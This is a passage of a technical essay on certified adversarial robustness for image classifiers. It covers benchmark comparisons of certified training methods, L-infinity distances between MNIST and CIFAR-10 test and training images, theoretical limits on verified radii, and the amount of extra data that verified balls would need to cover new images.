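| IBP | 98.26 | 93.80 | 55.99 | 35.28 |
| SortNet | 98.14 | 93.40 | 56.94 | 40.39 |
| SABR | 98.40 | 93.68 | 63.61 | 35.34 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 98.52 | 93.95 | 64.21 | 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | – | – | 64.60 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 98.53 | 93.98 | 65.08 | 35.84 |

Some of these margins are tiny. On MNIST at 0.1, AD-CERT leads by 0.01 points, which is one image in 10,000. Melis and colleagues also tuned α with certified accuracy in mind, which could easily have added a few certified images. The table is more useful for showing how little the method matters in three of the four columns. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all the methods except SortNet are within 0.6 points of one another, including plain IBP from 2018.

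A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the AD-CERT network at 0.3 on MNIST, a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack failed on 94.64% of the images, and the verifier proved robustness for 93.98%, which leaves about 66 of the 10,000 images undecided. On CIFAR-10, 3.3% of the images are undecided at 2/255 and 0.9% at 8/255. For 63% of the images at 8/255, either the network misclassifies the original image or AutoAttack finds an adversarial example, so loose verification can account for little of the low certified accuracy.

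The MNIST teacher at radius 0.1 withstands AutoAttack on 98.97% of the images, slightly more than the student, yet Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at approximately zero. They tested the first ten images, and the verifier could not prove any of them within 1,000 seconds. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true share as high as about a quarter, so "approximately zero" is too strong, but even a quarter is far below the student's 98.53%. The teacher may well have large robustness radii that no current verifier can confirm. By contrast, on the 72-neuron network that Carlini and colleagues studied, Reluplex finished 81 searches after adversarial training and only 38 before it. A verifier can still search through the neurons' states case by case in a network that small, but the teacher has seven layers, most of them convolutional, and far too many neurons for that.

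Certified training also seems to reduce the variation between seeds. Over three seeds on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was 0.15 points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-DIST and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. Three seeds are very few, and Le and Cao used a different dataset and radius. These figures still weaken their case against the 11 papers, because Le and Cao measured the spread on networks with ordinary training, while the papers report gains for methods designed to improve certified robustness.

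### Are verifiable regions tiny?

On MNIST, the distance to the nearest adversarial example depends on the network. Geng and colleagues took 0.05 as the largest verifiable radius. For one network, a verifier can prove that the label of 94% of test images stays the same at six times that radius, when every pixel changes at once by up to 0.3 (76 of 255 grey levels). That network's accuracy on unchanged images is 98.85%, slightly lower than its teacher's 99.43%.

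MNIST probably allows such large radii because its images are nearly black and white. A change of 0.3 can brighten a black pixel to at most 0.3 and darken a white one to no less than 0.7, so a network that effectively thresholds each pixel at 0.5 can still recover most of the digit. Thresholding fails once the change reaches 0.5, which can turn black and white pixels the same grey.

Photographs have no such gap between ink and background, and on CIFAR-10 the provable radii stay at a few grey levels. At two levels, the best network in the comparison is certifiably correct on 65% of the images. At eight levels, SortNet is certifiably correct on 40% and AD-CERT on 36%. Accuracy on unchanged images also falls much more than on MNIST. The AD-CERT network for eight levels labels 53.69% of them correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in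 many more classes, AD-CERT is certifiably correct on 28% of the images at a single grey level.

"Tiny" therefore fairly describes verifiable regions on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it fits only the regions of networks not trained for robustness. The larger MNIST radii weaken the comparison with 0.05, but the original example still holds. If the training image in that example had a certified radius of 0.3 instead of an adversarial example at 0.2, its ball would still end well short of the test image at 0.5294. Certified accuracy at 0.3 gives only a lower bound on each radius, though, so it doesn't show how much further a ball could extend.

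## How far natural test inputs are, and why

Coverage also depends on how far a new image is from the nearest training image, ideally one with the same label. This distance doesn't depend on the network. Most published measurements are of a related quantity, class separation, which is the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, such as an 8 and a 3. These measurements are still enough to estimate roughly how far new images are from the training data.

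### Distances between images of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured class separation on four image datasets. For every training image, they searched the training set for the closest image with a different label, and they did the same for every test image. Two of the datasets are new here: SVHN consists of digits from photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet of larger photographs in nine broad classes. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distances they found, next to the radius that researchers usually allow an attacker:

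| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

No MNIST test image is within 0.812 (207 grey levels) of a training image that shows a different digit. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of a different class is 56 grey levels, seven times the usual attack radius of 8.

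These minima exclude a few images that Yang and colleagues removed, three of SVHN's 73,257 and a handful from Restricted ImageNet. One SVHN picture occurs twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, which would make the separation zero. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear under both the cat and dog labels. A minimum over billions of pairs depends only on the closest pair, so a single labelling mistake can determine it.

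Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each image to the closest image of another class on six datasets. Five contain images, and the sixth (HAR) contains smartphone sensor readings of people's movements. They also removed duplicates and corrupted examples. The last column of the table refers to the most isolated image in each dataset:

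| Dataset | Examples | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| HAR | 2,947 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

The smallest distances are larger here than in the first table, at 0.88 instead of 0.737 for MNIST and 0.27 instead of 0.212 for CIFAR-10. This is mainly because Risse and colleagues used only 10,000 images from each of these datasets. Adding images can lower the smallest distance but never raise it. A set of 10,000 images forms about 50 million pairs, while the 60,000 MNIST training images form 1.8 billion, so the larger set has 36 times as many pairs that could be unusually close.

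In the first table, the test-to-training minimum is larger than the training-to-training minimum for every dataset, probably because of the same effect. On MNIST, the test-to-training search covers only 600 million pairs. A larger collection of handwritten digits would probably have a separation below 0.737.

### A bound from nearest-neighbour errors

If a test image and its closest training image have different labels, the test image's nearest-training distance is at least the class separation, so for MNIST it is at least 0.812.

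A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training image, so its error rate is the share of test images whose closest training image has a different label. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this classifier with the L-infinity distance in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* and give figures of 21.08% for MNIST and 81.77% for CIFAR-10. If these are error rates, about a fifth of MNIST test images lie at least 0.812 from every training image, and about four fifths of CIFAR-10 test images lie at least 0.220 away.

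The column that contains these figures is headed "Test Accuracy", almost certainly by mistake. If the heading were right, the shares would be swapped, with four fifths for MNIST and a fifth for CIFAR-10. But the text next to the table describes the error rate as "considerably high", and the appendix gives the same classifier's accuracies as 78.92% and 18.23%, which are exactly 100% minus the figures in the table. The column also lists 95.47% for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. That is far too high to be the accuracy of a method that compares raw pixels. The best of the six deep networks trained on CIFAR-100 in Barz and Denzler's *Do we train on test data?* (2019) reached 83% accuracy.

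The appendix's figures for CIFAR-100 are inconsistent. It gives the smallest distance between classes as 0 in the Euclidean norm but 0.067 in the L-infinity norm. Two images at Euclidean distance 0 are identical, so their L-infinity distance must also be 0. The bound is therefore unreliable for CIFAR-100, though the problem doesn't affect MNIST or CIFAR-10. For STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the figures are consistent, and 88.66% of the test images lie at least 0.345 from the training data.

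This bound concerns only the test images that the nearest-neighbour classifier gets wrong. On MNIST, it leaves open where the other 79% are.

### What random labels reveal

Yang and colleagues ran a control experiment that fills most of this gap, although its purpose was to show that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. They gave every training and test image a random label, then measured the distance from each test image to the closest training image with a different label.

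A random label has nothing to do with the picture. With ten equally likely labels, the search skips a random tenth of the training set and covers the rest. For nine test images in ten, the closest training image is among those it covers, so the result is exactly the nearest-training distance. For the remaining tenth, the result is the distance to some training image further away. These are the results for test images, with the real labels for comparison:

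| Dataset | Mean, real labels | Mean, random labels | Minimum, real labels | Minimum, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.812 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.220 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

The mean nearest-training distance on MNIST can't be more than 0.904, because the search never returns a distance that is too small. It can't be much less either. No L-infinity distance between images exceeds 1, so the tenth of the test images with inexact results can contribute at most 0.1 to the mean:

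0.904 ≤ 0.9 × (mean nearest-training distance) + 0.1 × 1

This puts the mean between about 0.89 and 0.90. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 0.42 to 0.475. The true mean is probably near the top of that range, since an image that loses its closest neighbour usually has another almost as close.

Geng and colleagues' test image of a 1, which is 0.5294 from the training set, is therefore unusually close to the training data. If a share p of the test images were within 0.5294, the mean distance would be at most 0.5294p + (1 − p), because no distance exceeds 1. Since the mean is 0.89, p is at most about 23%, so at least three quarters of MNIST test images are further from the training set than this one.

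Balls of radius 0.28 around all 60,000 MNIST training images almost certainly contain no more than two of the 10,000 test images. With random labels, the smallest distance from any test image to a training image with a different label was 0.290. The search could have missed a closer pair only if both images happened to get the same label, which has a one in ten chance. If three test images were closer than 0.29 to a training image, the chance of missing all three would be at most one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, balls of any radius below 0.098 around the CIFAR-10 training images almost certainly contain no more than two test images. That radius is about three times the usual attack radius.

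Geng and colleagues claimed a coverage of 0% without counting. These measurements largely support their claim for balls of a fixed size, even at radii much larger than the 0.05 they took from the verification competition. Coverage is close to zero whether or not the balls pass verification, because hardly any test images lie inside them.

At radius 0.3, the largest in the comparison of certified training methods, the balls around training images contain at least one test image. Given the mean distance, they can contain at most about 15% of test images, and the true share is probably much lower.

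The table also shows that the L-infinity distance between photographs depends little on what they depict. With real labels, the search skips all training images of the test image's own class, which is also about a tenth of the training set. On CIFAR-10, skipping these images instead of a random tenth raises the mean distance to the closest remaining training image from 0.475 to 0.479, a single grey level. On MNIST, the difference is 0.086, or 22 grey levels.

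### A stroke moved by one pixel

Two images are close in the L-infinity norm only if they nearly agree at every pixel. Two people writing the same digit almost never put the edges of their strokes in the same place, and one mismatched edge is enough to make the distance large.

A simple picture of a 1 might be a white vertical bar, 20 pixels tall and 3 pixels wide, on a black 28-by-28 background. Moving the bar one pixel to the right changes the 20 pixels along its left edge from 1 to 0 and the 20 pixels just beyond its right edge from 0 to 1. The other 744 pixels stay the same. The L-infinity distance between the two pictures is 1, the largest possible, although most people would struggle to tell them apart.

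If the bar stays in place and all 784 pixels change by 0.2, with the black ones brightened and the white ones darkened, the L-infinity distance is only 0.2. By this measure, the image with the slightly displaced bar is five times as far from the original as the image with every pixel altered.

Real MNIST strokes have grey edges, which reduce the effect of a shift. If each row of the bar has the brightness values 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 on black, a shift of one pixel changes four pixels per row by 0.5 each, so the distance is 0.5 instead of 1. But handwritten digits also differ in slant, thickness and shape, so even a training set with a copy of every digit in every position would contain few images that match a new one at all 784 pixels. Risse and colleagues observe that turning an MNIST image into one of another class almost always means flipping at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white.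 Turning a test image into its nearest training image usually takes almost as large a change, with a mean distance of about 0.9, even though the nearest training image shows the same digit for 79% of test images.

When an edge in a photograph shifts, a pixel changes only by the difference in brightness between the edge's two sides. If a grey dog with brightness 0.35 stands in front of a wall with brightness 0.8, moving the dog by one pixel changes the pixels along its outline by 0.45. This is why natural images are closer together on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values that must all be close. The provable radii are also smaller on CIFAR-10, and by a larger factor than the distances. The largest radius used in certified training is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The mean distance from a test image to its nearest training image is about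 three times that radius on MNIST and at least 13 times on CIFAR-10.

According to *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Lp distances such as L-infinity do not adequately measure perceptual similarity, and small geometric transformations can also produce adversarial examples. A network may therefore misclassify a shifted digit that lies far outside any ball a verifier would check.

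### How much depends on the norm

The two altered bars are almost equally far from the original in Euclidean distance. The shift changes 40 pixels by 1, which gives a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3, only 13% more than the 5.6 from changing every pixel by 0.2. The order reverses in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel differences, which is 40 for the shift and 157 for the change to every pixel.

The same thing happens with real images. Park and colleagues measured the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class in several norms. The table compares their results with the length of a change that uses the full L-infinity allowance at every pixel:

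| Norm | MNIST, 0.2 at every pixel | MNIST, closest images of different classes | CIFAR-10, 8/255 at every pixel | CIFAR-10, closest images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.2 | 0.812 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| Euclidean | 5.6 | 2.78 | 1.74 | 2.84 |
| L1 | 157 | 16.3 | 96 | 70 |

The closest MNIST images of different digits are four times as far apart as an image and its altered version in the L-infinity norm, but only half as far apart in the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding ratio is 7 in the L-infinity norm and 1.6 in the Euclidean norm, and it falls below 1 in the L1 norm.

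Class separation is again only a stand-in for the distance to the nearest training image, but *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) measures that distance. It reports an average squared difference per pixel between held-out images and their nearest training images of 0.0696 for MNIST and 0.1284 for CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. For images of the usual size with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, these correspond to Euclidean distances of about 3.7 and 9.9. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.2 therefore moves it further from the original, at 5.6, than a typical new digit is from its nearest training image.

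The 5.6 is the Euclidean length of one particular change, the one an attacker limited by the L-infinity norm would make. An attacker limited by Euclidean length can leave most pixels alone and concentrate on the ones that matter to the network, so the nearest adversarial example in that norm may be much closer than 5.6. The 5.6 figure therefore does not show that Euclidean balls cover the MNIST test set.

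Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity changes of 8/255. They allowed changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 in every pixel value. The network withstood the attack on fewer than 5% of the images, and most of the altered images looked almost identical to the originals. The nearest training image is typically much farther away, at a Euclidean distance of 9.9. The gap between adversarial and natural distances on CIFAR-10 is smaller in the Euclidean norm than in L-infinity, but it doesn't disappear.

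An image's nearest neighbour is also less likely to belong to the same class under the L-infinity norm than under the Euclidean or L1 norm. In tests by Park and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 96.92% accurate on MNIST with Euclidean distance, 96.31% with L1 and 78.92% with L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, it was 35.46% accurate with Euclidean distance, 39.59% with L1 and 18.23% with L-infinity. Euclidean and L1 distances depend on every pixel, so a few misplaced edges matter little if the rest of the image matches. L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single pixel, so one large mismatch makes two images far apart however similar they are elsewhere.

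### Near-duplicates

Some test images have a very close counterpart in the training set. Barz and Denzler searched CIFAR for such pairs by training a network and using its internal features to find each test image's nearest training image. A single annotator then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. They found training-set duplicates for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100.

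Most of these pairs come from the same camera shot but differ in colour, cropping or scaling. CIFAR-10 has no exact duplicates, which Barz and Denzler define as pairs in which almost all pixels are approximately identical. A shift or a change of colour is enough to make the L-infinity distance between near-duplicates considerable. The random-label experiment implies that almost certainly no more than two CIFAR-10 test images are within 0.098 of a training image. So at least 284 of the 286 duplicates lie outside every ball of radius 8/255 around a training image, and would even at three times that radius.

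A standard network, ResNet-110, classified all 286 of them correctly, while its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. It correctly classified training images after a small shift or a change of colour, even though the shifted copies were too far from the originals for an L-infinity certificate to cover.

The real exceptions are test images that are exact copies of training images. CIFAR-100 contains some, and in Restricted ImageNet the minimum distance with random labels is 0.000, which means that at least one test image is identical to a training image. Such a test image lies inside a ball of any radius around its training copy, but only because the network was trained on the same picture.

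## Whether a better network or more data could close the gap

On MNIST, the mean distance from a test image to its nearest training image is about 0.9, while the largest radius commonly used in certified training is 0.3. A network with larger robustness radii or a training set with more images would narrow this gap, but neither can narrow it much. The limits on the radius are easier to prove than the limits on what more data can do, and they hold for every possible classifier.

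### How large a robustness radius can be

Take a training image x of a 7 and a training image y of a 3, at distance s from each other. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives an image that is s/2 away from both. If a network had verified balls of radius s/2 around x and y, the average would lie in both balls, and the network would have to label it as both a 7 and a 3. The same reasoning works for any other point on the line between x and y. So for every pair of training images that have different labels and that the network classifies correctly,

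ρ(x) + ρ(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖∞

A radius shared by all training images must therefore stay below half the class separation. With the separations Yang and colleagues measured, this limit is 0.37 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) express the radius as a fraction of this limit and point out that no continuous function can reach the limit itself.

Geng and colleagues' test image of a 1 is at an L-infinity distance of 0.5294 from its nearest training image, so balls of a shared radius around the training images can't reach it. On CIFAR-10, test images are on average at least 0.42 from their nearest training image, about four times the limit on a shared radius.

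A network could still have much larger balls around a few images if the balls around their neighbours were smaller. On MNIST, the nearest image of a different digit is typically 0.99 away, so a training image of a 1 could have a radius of 0.53 as long as the nearest images of other digits had radii of at most 0.46. On CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is typically about 0.48 away, so a ball of radius 0.45 would leave that neighbour a radius of at most 0.03.

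The range of pixel values sets another limit. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every image. Every ball of radius 0.5 or more therefore contains this grey image, which a network can give only one label. If that label is 8, only images of 8s can have verified balls that large.

Therefore, a network that labels the grey image as anything other than a 1 cannot cover the test image of a 1 with a verified ball. A network that labels the grey image as a 1 might cover the test image, but its verified balls around images of the other nine digits all have radii below 0.5.

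Verified balls around the training images can cover at most about a third of the MNIST test set, for any network and any verifier. The mean distance from a test image to its nearest training image is at least 0.89, and no distance exceeds 1, so at most about 21% of test images are within 0.5 of the training set. Any others that the balls cover must belong to the one class the network assigns to the grey image, and the largest class, the 1s, makes up 11% of the test set. The true maximum is probably much lower, because 21% would require every test image to be exactly 0.5 or exactly 1 away from the training set.

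### Room for robustness

There is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than half the separation between classes. Yang and colleagues prove this for cases where possible inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member.

A genuine 7 is at distance 0 from the class of 7s and at least 2r from every other class. By the triangle inequality, changing the image by at most r changes each of these distances by at most r. The altered image is then at most r from the 7s and at least r from any other class, so its label stays the same, although two distances can tie at exactly r. If 0.737 were the true separation between digits, a 7 altered by 0.3 would be at most 0.3 from the 7s and at least 0.437 from every other class.

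Yang and colleagues conclude from their proof that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, although other researchers had suggested it might be unavoidable. The three methods that gave them the most robust networks also showed large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed those gaps.

The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every 7 that anyone could write, though, and a real classifier has only the 7s in its training set. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, show what an actual network can do with those. Where an ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum, a neuron in their networks computes the L-infinity distance between its input and a stored list of numbers w, plus a constant b:

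u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

As with SortNet, this limits how fast the outputs can change, so half the winning score's lead is a certified radius.

Zhang and colleagues construct a network of this kind by hand. Its first layer has one neuron per training image, which stores that image and outputs the distance dᵢ to it. The second layer has one neuron per class. The neuron for class j stores a large constant C in the positions of its own training images and 0 in all the others, and its bias is −C, so it outputs

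maxᵢ |dᵢ − C·[image i has label j]| − C

With pixels between 0 and 1, C is 4. A training image of class j at distance 0.3 contributes 3.7 to the maximum, one at distance 0.9 contributes 3.1, and images of other classes contribute at most 1. The maximum therefore comes from the nearest image of class j, and the score is minus the distance to that image. At an MNIST training image, the score for the correct class is 0 and every other score is at most −0.737. The correct class leads by at least 0.737, so the certified radius is about 0.37.

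This network has perfect certified accuracy on its training set, up to the theoretical limit. But it is just a nearest-neighbour classifier, and with the L-infinity distance such a classifier is only 18% accurate on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore be verified robust within a radius of 0.106 around every CIFAR-10 training image, more than three times the usual 8/255, and still misclassify most test images.

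Balls around training images can be both provably robust and useful if each class forms a tight cluster, with new images much closer to training images of their own class than to those of other classes. CIFAR-10 images don't cluster like this in the L-infinity norm. A new image is almost as far from its nearest training image as from the nearest one of a different class. This wide spacing leaves room for a robust boundary between the classes, but it also means that new images fall outside the balls.

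Trained networks are still far from the limit. Zhang and colleagues first trained distance nets on CIFAR-10 with an existing method, which penalises any training image whose correct score leads by less than 80/255. Only 1.62% of the training images reached that lead, and much longer training still left the share below 2.5%. The lead corresponds to a radius of 0.157, which is too large for the closest pairs of images, but the hand-built network would achieve it on most of the training set. A better training objective raised certified accuracy on the test set at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%, so part of the shortfall came from poor optimisation.

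Network size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on the training set either. Kim and colleagues study how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any N labelled examples robustly, mostly in the Euclidean norm. When the radius is a tiny fraction of the limit, about √N parameters are enough, the same as for fitting the examples without robustness. The number grows as the radius approaches the limit. For the L-infinity norm, they prove that when the radius exceeds half the limit, some datasets require at least as many first-layer neurons as there are input values (or one fewer than the number of examples, if that is smaller). For MNIST-sized images, that minimum is only 784 neurons.

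*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network may have to be exponentially large in the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary) to be robust on unseen data, even when well-separated classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists. The paper also conjectures that this explains why robust accuracy drops so much between training and test data. The bound is for the worst case, so it doesn't give the size that MNIST or CIFAR-10 would require.

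### Larger balls contain other digits

Any ball large enough to cover the test image of a 1 also contains pictures of something else, wherever its centre is. A ball of radius 0.5294 contains every image whose pixels all lie between 0.4706 and 0.5294, a range of 15 grey levels. That is enough to draw a 7 in grey on a slightly darker grey, which most people could probably still read. A robustness proof for this ball would show that the network labels the faint 7 as a 1.

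Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often smaller changes turn one digit into another. They drew 100 random images from the MNIST test set. For each one, their program took images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly to find the closest match, and used it to alter the test image by up to 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an image as relabelled if at least 70% of people agreed on a digit other than the original:

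| Largest change to any pixel | Relabelled, altered by program | Relabelled, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People relabelled none of the unaltered images. The percentages come from small samples, but if anything they understate the share of images with a different digit nearby, because a more skilful alteration might change people's minds where the one tested failed.

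The jump from 26% to 88% probably has to do with contrast. At 0.3, an erased white stroke keeps a brightness of 0.7, while a new stroke on black reaches only 0.3. At 0.4, the two strokes look much more alike, with brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.4. A network that thresholds each pixel at 0.5 still recovers the original digit, so it stays robust at 0.4 but labels these images differently than people do.

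Tramèr and colleagues found this disagreement in another group's published network, which had a proof of 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered by 0.4, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but people's answers only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's answers 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, which is false for many of these balls.

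Adversarial training increased the disagreement between networks and people. Among the program's images at radius 0.3 that people relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained adversarially for that radius agreed on none. There were only about 20 such images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same tendency across networks trained for a range of radii. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought these networks closer to people's answers, but a network with no defence was still closer.

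Half the distance between classes therefore overstates how far a correct label can extend. MNIST images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, and half of that is about 0.37. Yet for at least a fifth of the images, changing each pixel by no more than 0.3 can produce what people see as a different digit. MNIST contains only centred, straightened, nearly black-and-white digits, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version might not include the altered images they made.

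As the balls around training images grow, they begin to contain new images at about the same radius as they begin to contain images with a different correct label. On MNIST, both happen at around 0.3. On CIFAR-10, almost no test image is within 0.098 of the training set, and Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changes of the same size (25/255) can reliably fool human labellers. A network with much larger verified balls would cover a few more test images but would also prove wrong labels for others.

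Measuring distance differently wouldn't easily solve this problem. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would never make a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself.

### When balls around the data are enough

More training data would bring the nearest training image closer, so the balls would not need to be larger. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) works out how much closer it has to be. The paper assumes that natural inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. For example, if handwritten 1s differed only in slant, length, thickness and position on the grid, they would form a five-dimensional surface (position counts as two) in a 784-dimensional space.

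All inputs within some distance ε of a natural input form a tube around this surface. A classifier that resists changes of size ε to every natural input must be right throughout the tube, but balls around the training inputs cover only parts of it.

Suppose every natural input has a training input within distance δ, and let h be half the distance between the surfaces of different classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that balls of radius h around the training inputs contain the whole tube if

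δ ≤ h − ε

A point in the tube is within ε of a natural input, which is within δ of a training input, so the point is within ε + δ of that training input. Under the condition, ε + δ is at most h, so the point lies in the ball.

The condition applies to the L-infinity norm as well as the Euclidean norm. If it only has to cover natural inputs, ε can be 0. On MNIST, h is at most 0.37, so every digit that anyone might write would have to be within 0.37 of a training image. The actual mean distance is about 0.9. Robustness to changes of 0.1 as well would require every digit to be within 0.27. MNIST is far from meeting the condition, although the condition is sufficient rather than strictly necessary.

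A nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the tube if δ ≤ 2(h − ε), which is twice the distance the ball-based approach allows. In many dimensions, this factor of two greatly changes how many training points are needed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for two parallel flat surfaces with k dimensions each, the ball-based approach needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbour in the Euclidean norm, which is at least 90 times as many when k = 13.

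They also prove a more dramatic result, that balls around a fixed number of training points fill a vanishing share of the tube as the number of surrounding dimensions grows. For a surface of area A with two dimensions, in a space with d dimensions, their bound on the share filled by n balls of radius ε simplifies to

share ≤ 2π·ε²·n / (d·A)

In one experiment, the surfaces are two squares of side 20 that face each other at distance 2, with 450 training points spread over them in a grid. The balls have radius 1 and cover both squares completely. By the bound, they fill at most 29% of the tube of radius 1 in 12 dimensions, and at most 0.7% in 502 dimensions. Filling the tube around just one square in 502 dimensions would take at least 32,000 balls.

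Networks trained adversarially on these points became easier to attack as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions. Increasing the number of points to 6,498 helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points was still more robust.

This theorem concerns altered inputs, so it doesn't explain why verified balls miss new natural images, which lie on the surface itself. In the example with 502 dimensions, the balls fill less than 1% of the tube but still contain every point of the squares, including every test point. How many natural inputs the balls contain depends on how densely the training points cover the surface, and the number of surrounding dimensions needn't affect that.

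The theorem also applies only to the Euclidean norm, and its conclusion can fail in the L-infinity norm, where balls are hypercubes and stack without gaps. If one of the squares lies parallel to the coordinate axes, L-infinity balls of radius 1 centered on a grid of 121 points with spacing 2 fill its entire tube, in any number of dimensions. Curved or tilted surfaces may behave differently, and the surface of natural images is surely both curved and tilted.

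A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), replaced the balls with larger regions. The region around a training image contains every image that is closer to it than to any training image of another class. The paper's MNIST network was 76.3% accurate under attack at 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a well-known network trained adversarially at 0.3. Some of that accuracy may come from keeping the original label on images that people would relabel.

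Regions defined by nearest neighbours leave no gaps, so every test image lies in at least one of them. But a test image lies in a region of its own class only if its nearest training image has the right label, so these regions give the same errors as a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the L-infinity norm, the nearest training image has the right label for 79% of MNIST test images and 18% of CIFAR-10 test images.

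### How much more data it would take

Halving the spacing between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a square and eight times as many in a cube. In general, if natural images vary in m independent ways, the distance from a new image to the nearest of n training images should fall in proportion to n^(−1/m). To bring the nearest training image from 0.5294 to 0.2, the distance to the adversarial example in Geng and colleagues' comparison, the training set would have to grow by a factor of

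(0.5294 / 0.2)^m ≈ 2.65^m

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates m from the Euclidean distances between each image and its k nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows quickly with that distance, so an image's second neighbour is hardly further away than its first. With two neighbours, the estimate for a single image is 1 / ln(T₂/T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the distances to the first and second neighbours. If the second is 10% further away than the first, the estimate is 10.5 dimensions. The paper combines these estimates over many images.

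The table shows their results for four values of k, with the growth in training data that each would imply. For CIFAR-10, the calculation brings the nearest training image from 0.42, the lowest value compatible with the measured mean, to the usual attack radius of 8/255:

| Neighbours used (k) | MNIST dimension | MNIST, growth for 0.53 to 0.2 | CIFAR-10 dimension | CIFAR-10, growth for 0.42 to 8/255 |
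|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 910 | 13 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 11 | 45,000 | 21 | 5 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 12 | 118,000 | 25 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 20 | 13 | 313,000 | 26 | 2 × 10²⁹ |

For MNIST, this means between 55 million and 19 billion training images instead of 60,000. Even 19 billion is conceivable, especially if a program generates most of the images by shifting and distorting existing ones. But each image would need its own proof, and at one second per proof, 19 billion proofs would take about 600 years on a single machine. For CIFAR-10, even the smallest estimate is far too large to be feasible.

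Most test images would need more data than this, because the test image of a 1 is unusually close to the training set. Reducing a distance of 0.9 to 0.3 takes 3^m times as much data, or between about 2,200 and 1.6 million times as much on MNIST. Networks learn to classify digits with far less data. Pope and colleagues find that reaching a given test error takes more training images as the intrinsic dimension rises, but 60,000 images are already enough for about 99.5% accuracy.

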